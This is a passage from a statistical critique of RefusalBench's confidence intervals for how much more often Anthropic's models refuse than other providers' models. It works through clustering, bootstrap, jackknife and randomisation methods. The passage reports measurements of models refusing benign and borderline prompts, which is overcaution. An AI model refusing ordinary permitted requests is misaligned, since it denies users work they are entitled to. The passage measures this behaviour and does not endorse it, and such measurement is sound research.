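| Benign and borderline | Models | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Effect variation therefore explains nearly all of the prompt-clustered interval's width. Part of that variation arises because the regression fits one odds ratio to all three tiers. On average, this makes a benign prompt's sum about 3.7 too low, a borderline prompt's 1.7 too high, and a dual-use prompt's 2.0 too high. The sandwich formula treats these shifts as chance differences between prompts.

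Whether the misfit should count toward the standard error depends on how we imagine repeating the study. A new version of RefusalBench with 47 prompts at each tier would show much the same misfit, so it isn't a source of uncertainty about that benchmark's odds ratio. Without it, the standard error would be about 0.13. Clustering by prompt and fitting one odds ratio therefore gives an interval that is probably too wide for new prompts in the same mix of tiers.

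The four borderline scripting prompts that Anthropic's models mostly answered also have a large influence, accounting for about a fifth of the total sum of squares. The paper's task terms may reduce this share but can't remove it, because they apply equally to all providers and tiers. A benchmark with slightly more or fewer of these prompts could have a noticeably different prompt-clustered interval.

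### The paper's argument from a low ICC

RefusalBench treats the ICC of 0.022 as confirmation that standard errors clustered by prompt are appropriate and that a full mixed model is unnecessary, but the ICC can't support this conclusion. If the low ICC meant that prompts hardly mattered, clustering would be unnecessary, and the independence standard error of 0.059 would give an interval of about 19 to 24 instead of the reported 14.58 to 30.34. The ICC for prompts also doesn't measure whether responses from the same model are correlated, and the paper's own mixed model later shows that they are.

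The paper also gives two prompt variances on the log-odds scale, 0.405 and 0.85. Even the larger is compatible with the ICC of 0.022. A small change in a prompt's log odds changes a model's refusal rate p by about p(1 − p) times as much, and p(1 − p) averages only 0.064 over the 54 combinations of model and tier. The covariance between two models' responses to the same prompt is then about 0.064² × 0.85 = 0.0035, or roughly 2% of the outcome variance.

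So the ICC may well correctly measure how much all models agree about which prompts to refuse. All three numbers describe a prompt's general tendency to provoke refusals, which mostly cancels out in a comparison between providers. None of them measures how much the provider gap changes from prompt to prompt. The mixed model can't measure it either, because it gives each prompt one random term that applies equally to all 18 models. To measure it, the model would need a second random term for each prompt that applies only to Anthropic's models.

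Low agreement between companies can produce both a low average correlation within prompts and a provider gap that varies a lot. This happens when Anthropic's models refuse one set of prompts and other models refuse another.

### Checks that need the individual responses

The published rates don't include the other companies' refusal rates on individual prompts, so the reconstruction can't show how far these offset or add to the variation in Anthropic's. It also has to assume that Sonnet 4.6 and the Opus models refused the same prompts. And the published rates don't show which definition of refusal the regression used, which matters most for the models that rarely refuse.

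An analyst could resolve all of this with the project's file of judged responses, adjudicated.csv. The file has grown since the paper and, according to VibeCodingScientist, now has 14,094 rows, including 705 from Opus 4.8. Removing these and the 705 rows from Nemotron 3 Super leaves the 12,684 responses used in the regression.

An analyst could first reproduce the odds ratio of 21.03 under each definition of refusal and record the standard error that assumes independence, which the paper omits. The analyst could then calculate the provider gap on every prompt and compare its standard deviation with the predicted 34 percentage points. Finally, fitting the regression to the benign tier alone would remove the misfit between tiers. If effect variation is the right explanation, clustering by prompt should still widen the confidence interval from that fit, because Anthropic's refusal rates vary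 widely among benign prompts.

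## Adding bundles, and allowing for prompts and models together

Neither published interval accounts for bundles. RefusalBench's 141 prompts come from 47 templates, and clustering by prompt treats the three prompts in a bundle as independent. Clustering by model ignores both prompts and bundles. An analyst with the individual responses could fix both problems in a few lines of code, but the published numbers are enough to estimate how much the interval would change.

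### Clustering by bundle

*Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) gives the usual advice for nested groups, which is to cluster at the highest level, here the bundle. The sampling argument also supports clustering by bundle, since a new version of the benchmark would add whole bundles rather than single prompts.

The drawback is that the sandwich formula then averages over 47 clusters instead of 141. If the cluster totals followed a normal distribution, the estimated standard error would typically be off by about 6% with 141 clusters and 10% with 47 (own calculation). Cameron and Miller describe this as a trade-off between bias and variability, and prefer larger clusters until having too few becomes a concern. They put that point between 20 and 50 clusters of equal size, so 47 is near the top of the range.

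A short calculation bounds the effect on the interval. The sandwich formula uses one residual total per prompt. Suppose that each total has variance v and that any two totals in a bundle have correlation r. The sum of the three totals then has variance

3v + 6rv = 3v × (1 + 2r)

Clustering by prompt includes only the 3v term, so moving to bundles multiplies the variance by 1 + 2r. If r were 1, the standard error would rise from 0.187 to 0.187 × √3, or about 0.32, and the interval would run from about 11 to 40. If r is negative, the interval narrows.

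For the average score of a single model, r is usually positive. Miller reports that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each of 250 questions in several languages. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

In RefusalBench's provider comparison, r is probably negative. In the earlier reconstruction of the prompt-clustered standard error, fitting one odds ratio to all three tiers shifted a typical benign prompt's total by −3.7, a borderline prompt's by 1.7 and a dual-use prompt's by 2.0. Every bundle has one prompt from each tier, so these shifts sum to zero within a bundle. Clustering by bundle therefore removes the whole misfit component, which made up 977 of the 2,434 sum of squares and didn't reflect real uncertainty.

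A smaller effect works in the other direction. Anthropic's models mostly answered scripting prompts at both the benign and the borderline tier, so the totals in the five scripting bundles tend to be low together. This adds about 160 to 470 to the sum of squares, depending on which of those bundles contains the one benign prompt that all four models refused. The new sum is about 1,600 to 1,900, which gives a standard error of 0.14 to 0.16 instead of the reconstructed 0.174 (own calculation). This calculation leaves out the regression's task terms and differences in how often other companies' models refused each prompt, but it suggests that clustering by bundle would make the published interval 10 to 20% narrower on the log scale.

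*Testing for the Appropriate Level of Clustering in Linear Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) gives a formal test for choosing between fine and coarse clusters. The test multiplies the totals of each pair of fine clusters that share a coarse cluster, here two prompts in the same bundle, and adds up the products. If the fine clusters are uncorrelated, the sum should be close to zero relative to its standard error. In the reconstruction the sum is negative, so a one-sided test for positive correlation would not reject clustering by prompt. But the test can miss real correlation, in which case choosing the clusters by its result gives an interval that is too short. The economists recommend reporting intervals for every plausible level of clustering.

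### How matching helps comparisons between tiers

The bundles matter more when the comparison is between risk tiers. A template that provokes refusals tends to raise the refusal rate of its dual-use prompt and its benign prompt, and the difference between the two removes that shared part. If both rates have variance v across bundles and correlation c with each other, the difference has variance 2v(1 − c) instead of 2v. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions has the same form. His worked example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of only a third, but the formula gives a half.)

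Analysts who use matching have to cluster by bundle as well. In a paired experiment, one member of each pair receives the treatment, and economists often analyse the results using a regression with a separate constant for each pair. de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, proved that if the treatment effect does not vary, clustering by individual unit in such a regression gives, on average, half the true variance. The constant makes the two residuals in a pair equal and opposite, so the formula counts one deviation as two independent ones. An analyst who compared benign with dual-use prompts, gave each bundle its own constant and clustered by prompt would make the same mistake.

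### The interval for Youden's J

*RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones, to measure how well a model separates the tiers. Refusing every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt would give a J of 1. To get a confidence interval, the authors add the variances of the two rates, each based on 235 responses. They justify this by saying that the dual-use and benign bundles are disjoint, but the two sets of prompts, though disjoint, come from the same 47 bundles.

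Ignoring the matching makes the interval too wide whenever the two rates are positively correlated across bundles. Treating the five repeated answers as independent makes the interval too narrow, by a factor that reaches √5 (about 2.2) if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt. The Opus models are close to that consistent. The 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused account for 115 trials, and 112 trials changed to a refusal.

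The paper gives the formula for the interval but not the intervals themselves. The table shows approximate intervals for three models (own calculation, using the ordinary formula for the variance of a proportion). The fourth column treats the five answers to each prompt as one observation. The last column does the same and also assumes the strongest correlation between tiers that the model's refusal rates allow.

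| Model | J | Paper's method | One observation per prompt | With the strongest possible matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.298 | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.90 |

If repeated answers agree this closely, repeats cause the larger error. Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt, so its dual-use rate has no variation for matching to cancel. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between tiers can't exceed about 0.44.

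The paper calls Grok 4.20 the best-calibrated model in the panel, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a J of 0.677. The gap of 0.11 is 2.7 standard errors under the paper's method but only 1.2 with one observation per prompt, although comparing the two models bundle by bundle might recover some precision. The fall in J from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is much better supported. It comes from 21 of the 47 benign prompts (45%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points).

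Existing theory is enough to calculate a better interval. For each bundle, the analyst subtracts the benign refusal rate from the dual-use rate, then divides the standard deviation of the 47 differences by √47 to get the standard error. This accounts for both the repeats and the matching. The paper already calculates these differences for another test.

### Two-way clustering

Bundles leave the larger problem unsolved, which is to allow for new prompts and new models at once. Two-way clustering does this by including the product of two residuals in the sandwich formula if the responses share a prompt or a model. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller showed that an analyst can get this from three ordinary clustered variances:

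two-way variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by model − variance clustered by cell

Two responses from the same cell (one model's answers to one prompt) share both a prompt and a model, so the first two variances together count each such pair twice. Subtracting the third removes the duplicate. The method works for both linear and logistic regression and leaves the odds ratio unchanged. MacKinnon and colleagues trace the idea to a 2006 paper by Miglioretti and Heagerty.

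For RefusalBench, the first two variances are 0.187² = 0.035 and 0.666² = 0.444. The third is unpublished but must be small. If repeated answers were independent, it would be close to the independence variance of about 0.003, and if they were identical, it would be about five times that, or 0.017. The two-way standard error is therefore

√(0.035 + 0.444 − 0.003) ≈ 0.69

or 0.68 with the larger subtraction. The interval runs from roughly 5.5 to 81, compared with 5.70 to 77.55 when clustering by model alone (own calculation). Models contribute more than 90% of the variance. Replacing prompts with bundles would hardly matter either. Even with the highest possible bundle-clustered standard error, 0.32, the two-way figure would be at most 0.74.

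Cameron and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of how wages depend on the injury risk in a worker's industry and occupation. Adding clustering by occupation to clustering by industry changed the standard errors only modestly. Industry risk has one value per industry, just as provider has one value per model, so most of the correction came from clustering by industry.

Clustering by cell alone does not allow for both prompts and models, though it is a common mistake to assume that it does. It gives 2,538 clusters and treats one model's answers to two different prompts as independent. In RefusalBench it would allow only for the repeated answers, giving a standard error of at most 0.13 and an interval no wider than about 16 to 27.

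Whether two-way clustering is appropriate depends on the question. According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), the design justifies it if sampling is clustered along both dimensions, if treatment assignment is clustered along both, or if sampling is clustered along one and assignment along the other. The first condition holds if the reader regards both the prompts and the models as samples. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) adds that clustering on an extra dimension does no harm in large samples when responses are uncorrelated along it, because the result approaches the correct one-way variance. This result doesn't help a buyer choosing among the tested models, because responses are strongly correlated within each model whether or not the panel of models is fixed.

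### When the subtraction goes wrong

The subtraction can produce strange results in small datasets. In the earlier example with four models and three prompts, the variance was 0.375 clustered by prompt and 2.25 clustered by model. Each cell held one response, so the variance clustered by cell is the independence variance, 1.5. Two-way clustering gives

0.375 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 1.125

The standard error is 1.06, well below the 1.50 from clustering by model alone, so allowing for more correlation has apparently made the estimate more precise. If the model-clustered variance had been below 1.125, the two-way variance would have been negative and the standard error undefined.

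In Cameron and colleagues' experience, negative variances are rare and occur mainly when there are very few clusters and no real need to cluster on the second dimension. They suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) gives a reason to do the same whenever the two-way variance is smaller than either one-way variance, since in large samples it never should be. In the small example, this restores the standard error of 1.50. The rule doesn't change the result for RefusalBench, because its two-way variance is already larger than both one-way variances.

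The theory also requires many clusters in both dimensions, so the 18 models are the limiting factor. Cameron and colleagues tested the method on the earnings of 1.36 million American women in 50 states over 21 years. They invented a law that applied in randomly chosen states and years, with some correlation along both dimensions, and checked how often a test at the 5% level found an effect that didn't exist. The false-positive rate was 93% without clustering, more than 17% with one-way clustering, and 8.9% with two-way clustering, which is still too high.

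### Crossed random effects

A mixed model handles both dimensions by describing the variation instead of summing residuals. With crossed random effects, the regression becomes

log odds of refusal = constant + b × (1 for Anthropic) + task + tier + a random term for the model + a random term for the prompt

This is the form of RefusalBench's own mixed model. Psycholinguists use mixed models for participants and items, and evaluators have begun to use them for language models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives each language model a fixed term and each question a random one, and shows that Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases. This suits comparing the tested models on new questions, but generalising to other models requires the model term to be random too.

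These terms still leave out variation in the provider gap from prompt to prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering an extra term for such variation, called a random slope, when a condition varies within items. If the slope's variance is τ², the variance of b is roughly

(variance between models) × (1/4 + 1/14) + τ²/141 + smaller terms

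With the published between-model variance of 2.70, the first part is 0.87. Even a τ² of 10 would add only 0.07, so leaving out the slope has little effect when the models are treated as random. If an analyst treated the models as fixed, the first part would disappear, and leaving out the slope would make the interval far too narrow.

The choice of terms also depends on what the data can distinguish. *DEPART* (2026) fitted a mixed model to seven language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, with random terms for each pairing of model, benchmark and language. It left out a term for the three-way combination because each combination had only one observation, which would have made the term indistinguishable from noise. RefusalBench has five answers for each pairing of model and prompt, so a mixed model could include a term for that pairing. But for many pairings all five answers are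 identical, which is compatible with arbitrarily extreme log odds, so the term's estimated variance would depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution.

It is easy to choose the wrong terms for a mixed model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* uses its own first attempt, which covered six language models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, as an example of a badly specified structure.

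Even with the right terms, the method assumes that the random variation is the same size throughout. In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, a standard error based on two-way random effects worked very well when this was true, and better than two-way clustering when there were few clusters. When the noise depended on the predictors, it produced false positives at least 8.5% of the time, and usually more often than a method that ignored clustering. RefusalBench violates the assumption badly, since refusal rates vary far less among Anthropic's models than among the others. An analyst could estimate a separate variance for each group, but would have only four models for estimating Anthropic's. Cameron and Miller see no obvious way to make the standard errors robust afterwards, as the sandwich estimator does for simpler regressions.

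The mixed model also estimates a conditional odds ratio, so its interval would be centred on a different number from 21.03, probably a much larger one.

### Resampling models and prompts

A bootstrap avoids both the subtraction and the assumed distributions. It repeatedly draws new datasets from the existing one and recalculates the odds ratio each time. The result depends on what the analyst redraws. RefusalBench's own bootstrap redraws the five answers within each cell, so it measures only the randomness of a model's answers to a fixed prompt. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about intervals that treat every observation as independent, which apply only to the evaluation set used.

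To allow for both prompts and models, the analyst resamples models and prompts separately, with replacement. If a model is drawn twice and a prompt three times, each of that model's answers to that prompt appears six times in the new dataset. Five such answers would fill 30 rows, as in a worked example in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). For RefusalBench, the analyst should draw whole bundles instead of prompts.

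Statisticians call this the pigeonhole bootstrap. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that it gives reasonable variances even when the data are unbalanced and some units vary more than others, which is an advantage over the mixed model here. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves it valid in large samples for a wide range of estimators.

According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed random effects, and that redrawing rows and columns separately gives a variance that is slightly too large. This is because, to a first approximation, the bootstrap adds the variance clustered by cell, while the two-way formula subtracts it. The bootstrap variance can therefore never be negative. For RefusalBench, the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.70 and an interval of roughly 5.3 to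 83, almost the same as two-way clustering (own calculation). In the example with 12 responses, the standard error is 2.03 with the bootstrap and 1.06 with two-way clustering.

This approximation assumes that the odds ratio changes smoothly as models are redrawn, which is doubtful with so few models. If the analyst draws 18 models from the whole panel, about 1% of the new datasets contain no Anthropic model, so their odds ratio can't be calculated. Drawing four models from Anthropic's four and 14 from the others avoids this. But about 32% of those datasets lack Opus 4.7, and about 35% lack Kimi K2.6, the comparison group's most frequent refuser. The odds ratio rises sharply without Kimi K2.6, so the bootstrap distribution is likely to be lumpy and skewed, and its percentiles may differ noticeably from an interval based on 1.96 standard errors.

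## When there are few models and one provider of interest

The sandwich formula relies on having many clusters, but RefusalBench's model-clustered interval uses only 18, four of which are Anthropic models. With so few clusters, the standard error tends to be too small and is itself imprecise. Both problems get worse when the group of interest has few clusters, even if the other group has many.

No number of clusters guarantees reliable inference. According to the guide by MacKinnon and colleagues, ordinary cluster-robust inference can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. They warn particularly about comparisons in which one group has six clusters or fewer, as in RefusalBench.

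### Why the standard error is too small

The sandwich formula measures how far each model's refusal rate lies from its group's average. That average includes the model's own rate, which makes the distance smaller. If the true variance between models is ω² and a group has J models, the squared distances add up on average to (J − 1)ω² instead of Jω². The formula therefore understates the group's part of the variance by a fraction 1/J, which is 7% for the 14 models from other companies, 25% for Anthropic's four, and 100% for a group of one.

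Many programs multiply the whole variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of clusters. With 18 models, this raises the standard error by only 3%. The correction scales both groups' contributions to the variance equally, so it can't fix an underestimate that comes mainly from the smaller group.

### Allowing for a noisy standard error

If the model totals followed a normal distribution with equal variances, a standard error based on 18 clusters would typically be off by about 17%. A t distribution allows for this noise by using a larger multiplier than 1.96. The usual choice is G − 1 degrees of freedom, here 17, for which the multiplier is 2.11. RefusalBench's interval becomes

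exp(3.046 ± 2.11 × 0.666), or about 5.2 to 86

and the p-value rises from 0.000005 to about 0.0003 (own calculation).

Software doesn't always make this adjustment. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb note in *LOGITJACK*, a program for logistic regression, that the statistics package Stata bases the degrees of freedom on the number of observations, so with 12,684 responses the multiplier would still be 1.96.

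Even 17 may be too many. Bell and McCaffrey proposed calculating the degrees of freedom from the design of the study, on the assumption that all errors vary equally. Applied to the average refusal rates of four models and 14 models, their approach gives

(1/4 + 1/14)² / [(1/4)²/3 + (1/14)²/13] ≈ 4.9

With so few degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.59 and the interval runs from 3.7 to 118. The degrees of freedom are low because the four Anthropic models would supply most of the uncertainty if all models varied equally. In RefusalBench the Anthropic models vary much less than the others, and putting the observed variances into the same formula gives about 16 degrees of freedom. Which value to use depends on whether the small spread is typical of Anthropic's models or partly an accident of which four were in the panel, and we can't tell from four near-identical models.

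### How often the methods give false positives

In the guide, MacKinnon and colleagues test the methods on American survey data about teenagers' work and schooling. They invented a law, applied it to between 15 and 35 randomly chosen states from a random year onward, and tested whether it had an effect. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting and outcome. Because the law was fictitious, a test at the 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time.

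Without clustering, the tests found one 42% to 62% of the time. The table gives the rates with clustering by the 51 states (counting the District of Columbia) or by nine regions. The jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap are corrections explained below.

| Method | 51 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich with a t distribution | 7.0% to 10.0% | 7.3% to 9.1% |
| Jackknife with a t distribution | 4.9% to 6.6% | 4.5% to 5.5% |
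| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.6% to 5.8% | 4.9% to 6.8% |

Fifty-one clusters did no better than nine because the states differ greatly in size. California supplied 144,914 of the 1.5 million teenagers in the larger dataset, while the median state supplied 22,845. RefusalBench doesn't have this problem, since its clusters are all the same size. Its difficulty is having few clusters in the group of interest, which the simulations did not test because the invented law always covered at least 15 states. The simulations also used linear regression.

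There is less evidence on logistic regression, and it is less encouraging. In *Cluster-robust jackknife and bootstrap inference for logistic regression models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb found that the usual sandwich variance "can be very unreliable" there too, and their simulations strongly favoured versions of the jackknife and the bootstrap.

### Bias-reduced and jackknife variances

The bias-reduced variance, known as CR2 or CV2, enlarges the residuals before squaring them. When the regression does nothing but compare two groups and the clusters are equal in size, this correction multiplies each group's variance by J/(J − 1), which exactly cancels the shortfall. The factor is 1.33 for Anthropic's four models and 1.08 for the other 14. Anthropic's models contribute only 14% of the variance in the crude reconstruction from overall refusal rates, so the standard error rises by 5 or 6%.

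The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, refits the regression and records how much the coefficient moves. If b is the full estimate and b₍g₎ the estimate without cluster g, the variance is

[(G − 1)/G] × Σ(b₍g₎ − b)²

In the same two-group comparison, linear regression gives factors of about [J/(J − 1)]², which overcorrect slightly. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes Hansen's proof that, for linear regression, a version without the factor (G − 1)/G is never too small on average, regardless of the cluster sizes or how few clusters receive the treatment.

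In logistic regression, leaving out a model can have a much larger effect than these factors suggest. The table shows this effect for a regression on RefusalBench's published refusal rates with terms for provider and tier but not task type (own calculation).

| Model left out | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 |
| Any other model | 20.6 to 23.1 |

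The jackknife standard error is 0.95, compared with 0.72 from the sandwich formula for the same regression. Kimi K2.6 alone accounts for two thirds of the jackknife variance, and dropping it raises the coefficient by 0.81.

Refitting a large regression many times can be slow, so *LOGITJACK* offers a linear approximation, which MacKinnon and colleagues describe as giving very similar results in practice. Here a linear step predicts a rise of only 0.59 when Kimi K2.6 is removed from the panel. With 18 models, refitting takes seconds and is the safer option.

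The next table applies each correction to the published standard error of 0.666, assuming that this figure does not already include a small-sample correction. The last two rows increase the standard error by the same proportion as in the reconstructions.

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.67 | 1.96 | 5.7 to 78 |
| 17 degrees of freedom | 0.67 | 2.11 | 5.2 to 86 |
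| 4.9 degrees of freedom | 0.67 | 2.59 | 3.7 to 118 |
| CR2, 17 degrees of freedom | 0.70 | 2.11 | 4.8 to 93 |
| Jackknife, 17 degrees of freedom | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.3 to 135 |

All of these intervals exclude 1, but the lower end is less certain than the published 5.70 suggests. The jackknife interval may be somewhat too wide, because jackknife tests sometimes reject less often than they should.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

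The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one simulated from the data. To test whether two groups differ in a linear regression, the analyst

1. fits the regression without the group term, as if there were no difference;
2. flips the signs of all the residuals in a randomly chosen half of the clusters, on average, and adds the residuals back to the fitted values to make a new dataset;
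3. calculates the difference between the groups in the new dataset and divides it by its clustered standard error, which gives a t-statistic;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and counts how often the new t-statistic is at least as large as the original one, ignoring its sign.

The bootstrap flips the signs of all residuals in a cluster together, which preserves the correlation between them. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running some version of this test almost every time. It can change a p-value noticeably. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), a study of gender in language-model output, clustered its responses by task, with 22 tasks in all. The p-value for its main result was 0.0002 with the ordinary method and 0.0018 with the bootstrap.

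Step 2 doesn't work for logistic regression because a response must be 0 or 1, and adding a flipped residual to a predicted probability usually gives some other number. The logistic versions instead flip the signs of each cluster's contribution to the estimating equation, using a linear approximation. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, the ordinary bootstrap failed to converge for a yes-or-no outcome with 66 test items and gave uninformative p-values for several other outcomes. The study relied on a randomisation test where the logistic version failed.

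RefusalBench has 18 models, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to flip the signs, few enough to compute the t-statistic for every one. In a linear regression of refusal on provider alone, about 1,800 of them give a t-statistic at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.007 (own calculation).

In all 1,800 of those cases, the four Anthropic models have the same sign. When their signs differ, the Anthropic average shrinks and its standard error grows, so the t-statistic can't get close to the observed one. Four models share a sign one time in eight, two models share one half the time, and a single model always does. Smaller groups therefore produce large bootstrap t-statistics more often, which makes it harder to reject the hypothesis of no difference. For very small groups, the p-value can be far too high.

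### Relabelling the models

A randomisation test needs no standard error. It measures how unusual the observed difference would be if the provider labels had been assigned at random. There are 3,060 ways to choose four models out of 18. The four Anthropic models refused 78.9% of the time on average, and only seven other sets of four have an equal or higher average. All seven include Kimi K2.6. Counting the Anthropic set itself, the p-value is 8/3,060, or about 0.003 (own calculation), compared with the published 0.000005.

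The analyst can also rank the sets by t-statistic instead of average refusal rate. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *When and How to Deal with Clustered Errors in Regression Models*, found this generally more reliable when clusters differ and more than one is treated. Anthropic's models rank higher by t-statistic because they resemble each other. Only three other sets have a larger t-statistic, so the p-value falls to 4/3,060, or about 0.001.

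Randomisation tests are exact when labels are assigned at random, as in an experiment, but company labels are not assigned that way. The test also treats every set of four models as equally likely to share a label, including sets drawn from four different companies, even though a label covers all of a company's models at once. If Anthropic's four models share a filter, they are closer to one observation than to four, and the test should relabel whole companies.

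### Why clustering by provider fails

The usual advice for nested groups is to cluster at the highest level, which here means the 12 providers. This advice fails here because the regression's predictor only indicates whether a model comes from one particular provider.

As with any logistic regression that has a term for Anthropic, the fitted probabilities μ satisfy

Σ (Y − μ) = 0, summing over all of Anthropic's responses

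When models are the clusters, this sum has four parts, one for each model. The parts add up to zero, but the sandwich formula adds their squares, which don't cancel. When providers are the clusters, the sum has only one part, which is zero, so its square is zero too. In a regression on provider alone, the formula therefore gives Anthropic's refusal rate a standard error of zero.

(With terms for risk tier, Anthropic's part is no longer exactly zero, but the remainder comes from the misfit between tiers and contains no information about how much providers differ.)

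Based on overall refusal rates, the standard error is 0.54 when clustering by provider and 0.55 when clustering by model (own calculation). Clustering by provider leaves the company of interest out of the formula, so an analyst could wrongly conclude from the similar figures that correlation within companies hardly matters.

The size of the error is easy to work out if providers' log odds of refusal vary with variance ω² and each provider counts equally. The difference between one provider and the average of 11 others has variance

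ω² × (1 + 1/11) = ω² × 12/11

The sandwich formula includes only the second term, ω²/11, and slightly underestimates it. The true variance is about 12 times the estimate, so the standard error should be about 3.5 times as large. With G providers, the standard error should be about √G times as large, so adding unmarked providers makes the problem worse. This agrees with MacKinnon and Webb, who write that a t-statistic five times too large would not be unusual with one treated cluster.

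The corrections can't recover the missing information:

- CR2 would have to multiply Anthropic's part by J/(J − 1) with J = 1, which means dividing by zero.
- The jackknife has to leave out Anthropic at some point, and then there is no provider effect to estimate. Hansen's version, for linear regression, sets the missing coefficient to zero. The coefficient then moves by its full size, so the standard error is at least as large as the estimate and the effect can never be significant.
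- The wild cluster bootstrap almost never rejects. In simulations with 400,000 repetitions, MacKinnon and Webb often saw no rejections at all at the 5% level.

One can instead estimate the variation from the other providers, assuming that Anthropic would vary as they do. The log odds of the 11 other companies' average refusal rates have a standard deviation of about 2.9. Anthropic's log odds are 4.3 higher than the mean for those companies. The standard error of that difference is 2.9 × √(12/11), or about 3.0, which gives a t-statistic of 1.4 with 10 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.19 (own calculation). The result is rough because the log odds of companies that almost never refuse depend on a handful of responses.

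### One provider out of twelve

A randomisation test at the provider level gives a similar answer without assuming a distribution. The Anthropic label could have gone to any of 12 companies. By average refusal rate, Anthropic ranks second:

| Provider | Models | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 94.6% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 78.9% |
| xAI | 1 | 46.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 43.3% |
| MiniMax | 1 | 8.5% |
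| Seven others | 9 | 0.1% to 4.7% |

Two of the 12 labels, including Anthropic's own, give a rate at least as high as Anthropic's, so the p-value is 2/12, or about 0.17. Some analysts leave out the actual label and would report 1/11, or 0.09. On dual-use prompts alone, Anthropic ranks first, which gives 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest p-value possible with 12 providers. A p-value of 0.05 would require at least 20 providers, with Anthropic ranked first.

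MacKinnon and Webb describe a way to avoid such coarse p-values by generating many bootstrap datasets for each relabelling. This allows more possible p-values, but the data would still include only one provider of interest, Anthropic.

For someone describing these services as they were in May 2026, the providers are fixed and no relabelling is needed. The remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts and, if the reader wants to generalize to other models from the same companies, from the models. With the providers fixed, the gap between Anthropic and the others is large by every applicable method, so the p-value of 0.17 doesn't mean that the gap may be zero.

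The provider-level test matters for claims about why Anthropic's models refuse more. *RefusalBench* suggests that the gap is consistent with a deliberate alignment philosophy, and cites Anthropic's published training method and its policy on dangerous capabilities. That may be correct, but a general claim that companies with such policies refuse more would be based on only one company. Moonshot AI's only model in the panel refused even more often, so a high refusal rate can evidently arise in other ways.

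More Anthropic models would make the estimate for Anthropic more precise but would not add a second company. Testing the general claim would require classifying companies by their policies before looking at the refusal rates, and finding several of each kind. Even two companies with the policy of interest out of 12 would help, because there are 66 possible pairs, so the lowest possible p-value would fall from 1/12 (0.083) to 1/66 (0.015).

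## Checking the same predictions in other benchmarks

RefusalBench's two intervals fit the design-effect predictions, but a single dataset could fit by chance. A proper test requires the same estimate under at least two clusterings. Most benchmark papers publish one clustering or none, but two studies from 2026 publish at least two. Several others only illustrate a mechanism, though readers can often roughly calculate the missing standard error from their tables.

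### One estimate, several clusterings

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent ten models 216 political requests, covering 18 topics in 12 versions each. The versions differed in whether the user wanted help with organising people or only with expressing an opinion, whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Another 12 requests were about non-political activities, such as tree planting.

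The four models from Chinese developers refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion. This gap was 18.8 percentage points larger for political requests than for unpolitical ones. The p-value was 0.037 with topics as clusters and 0.26 with a wild bootstrap across the four models.

Clustering by model did not make the interval much wider, since the model-clustered standard error is 8.2 points and the topic-clustered p-value implies one of 8 to 9 points. The p-values differ because there are only four model clusters. Replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with three degrees of freedom raises the model-clustered p-value from 0.02 to about 0.11 (own calculation), and the bootstrap raises it further.

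Two other estimates in the paper are a better test of the confidence interval widths. Liu and colleagues report each effect separately for the four models. The standard deviation of the four values, divided by √4, approximates the model-clustered standard error (own calculation).

| Comparison, political requests | Effect in each of the four models | Average | Standard error by topic | Standard error by model |
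|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising or expressing an opinion | 49, −2, 42, 19 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Set in China or abroad | 38, 79, 58, 74 | 62.2 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

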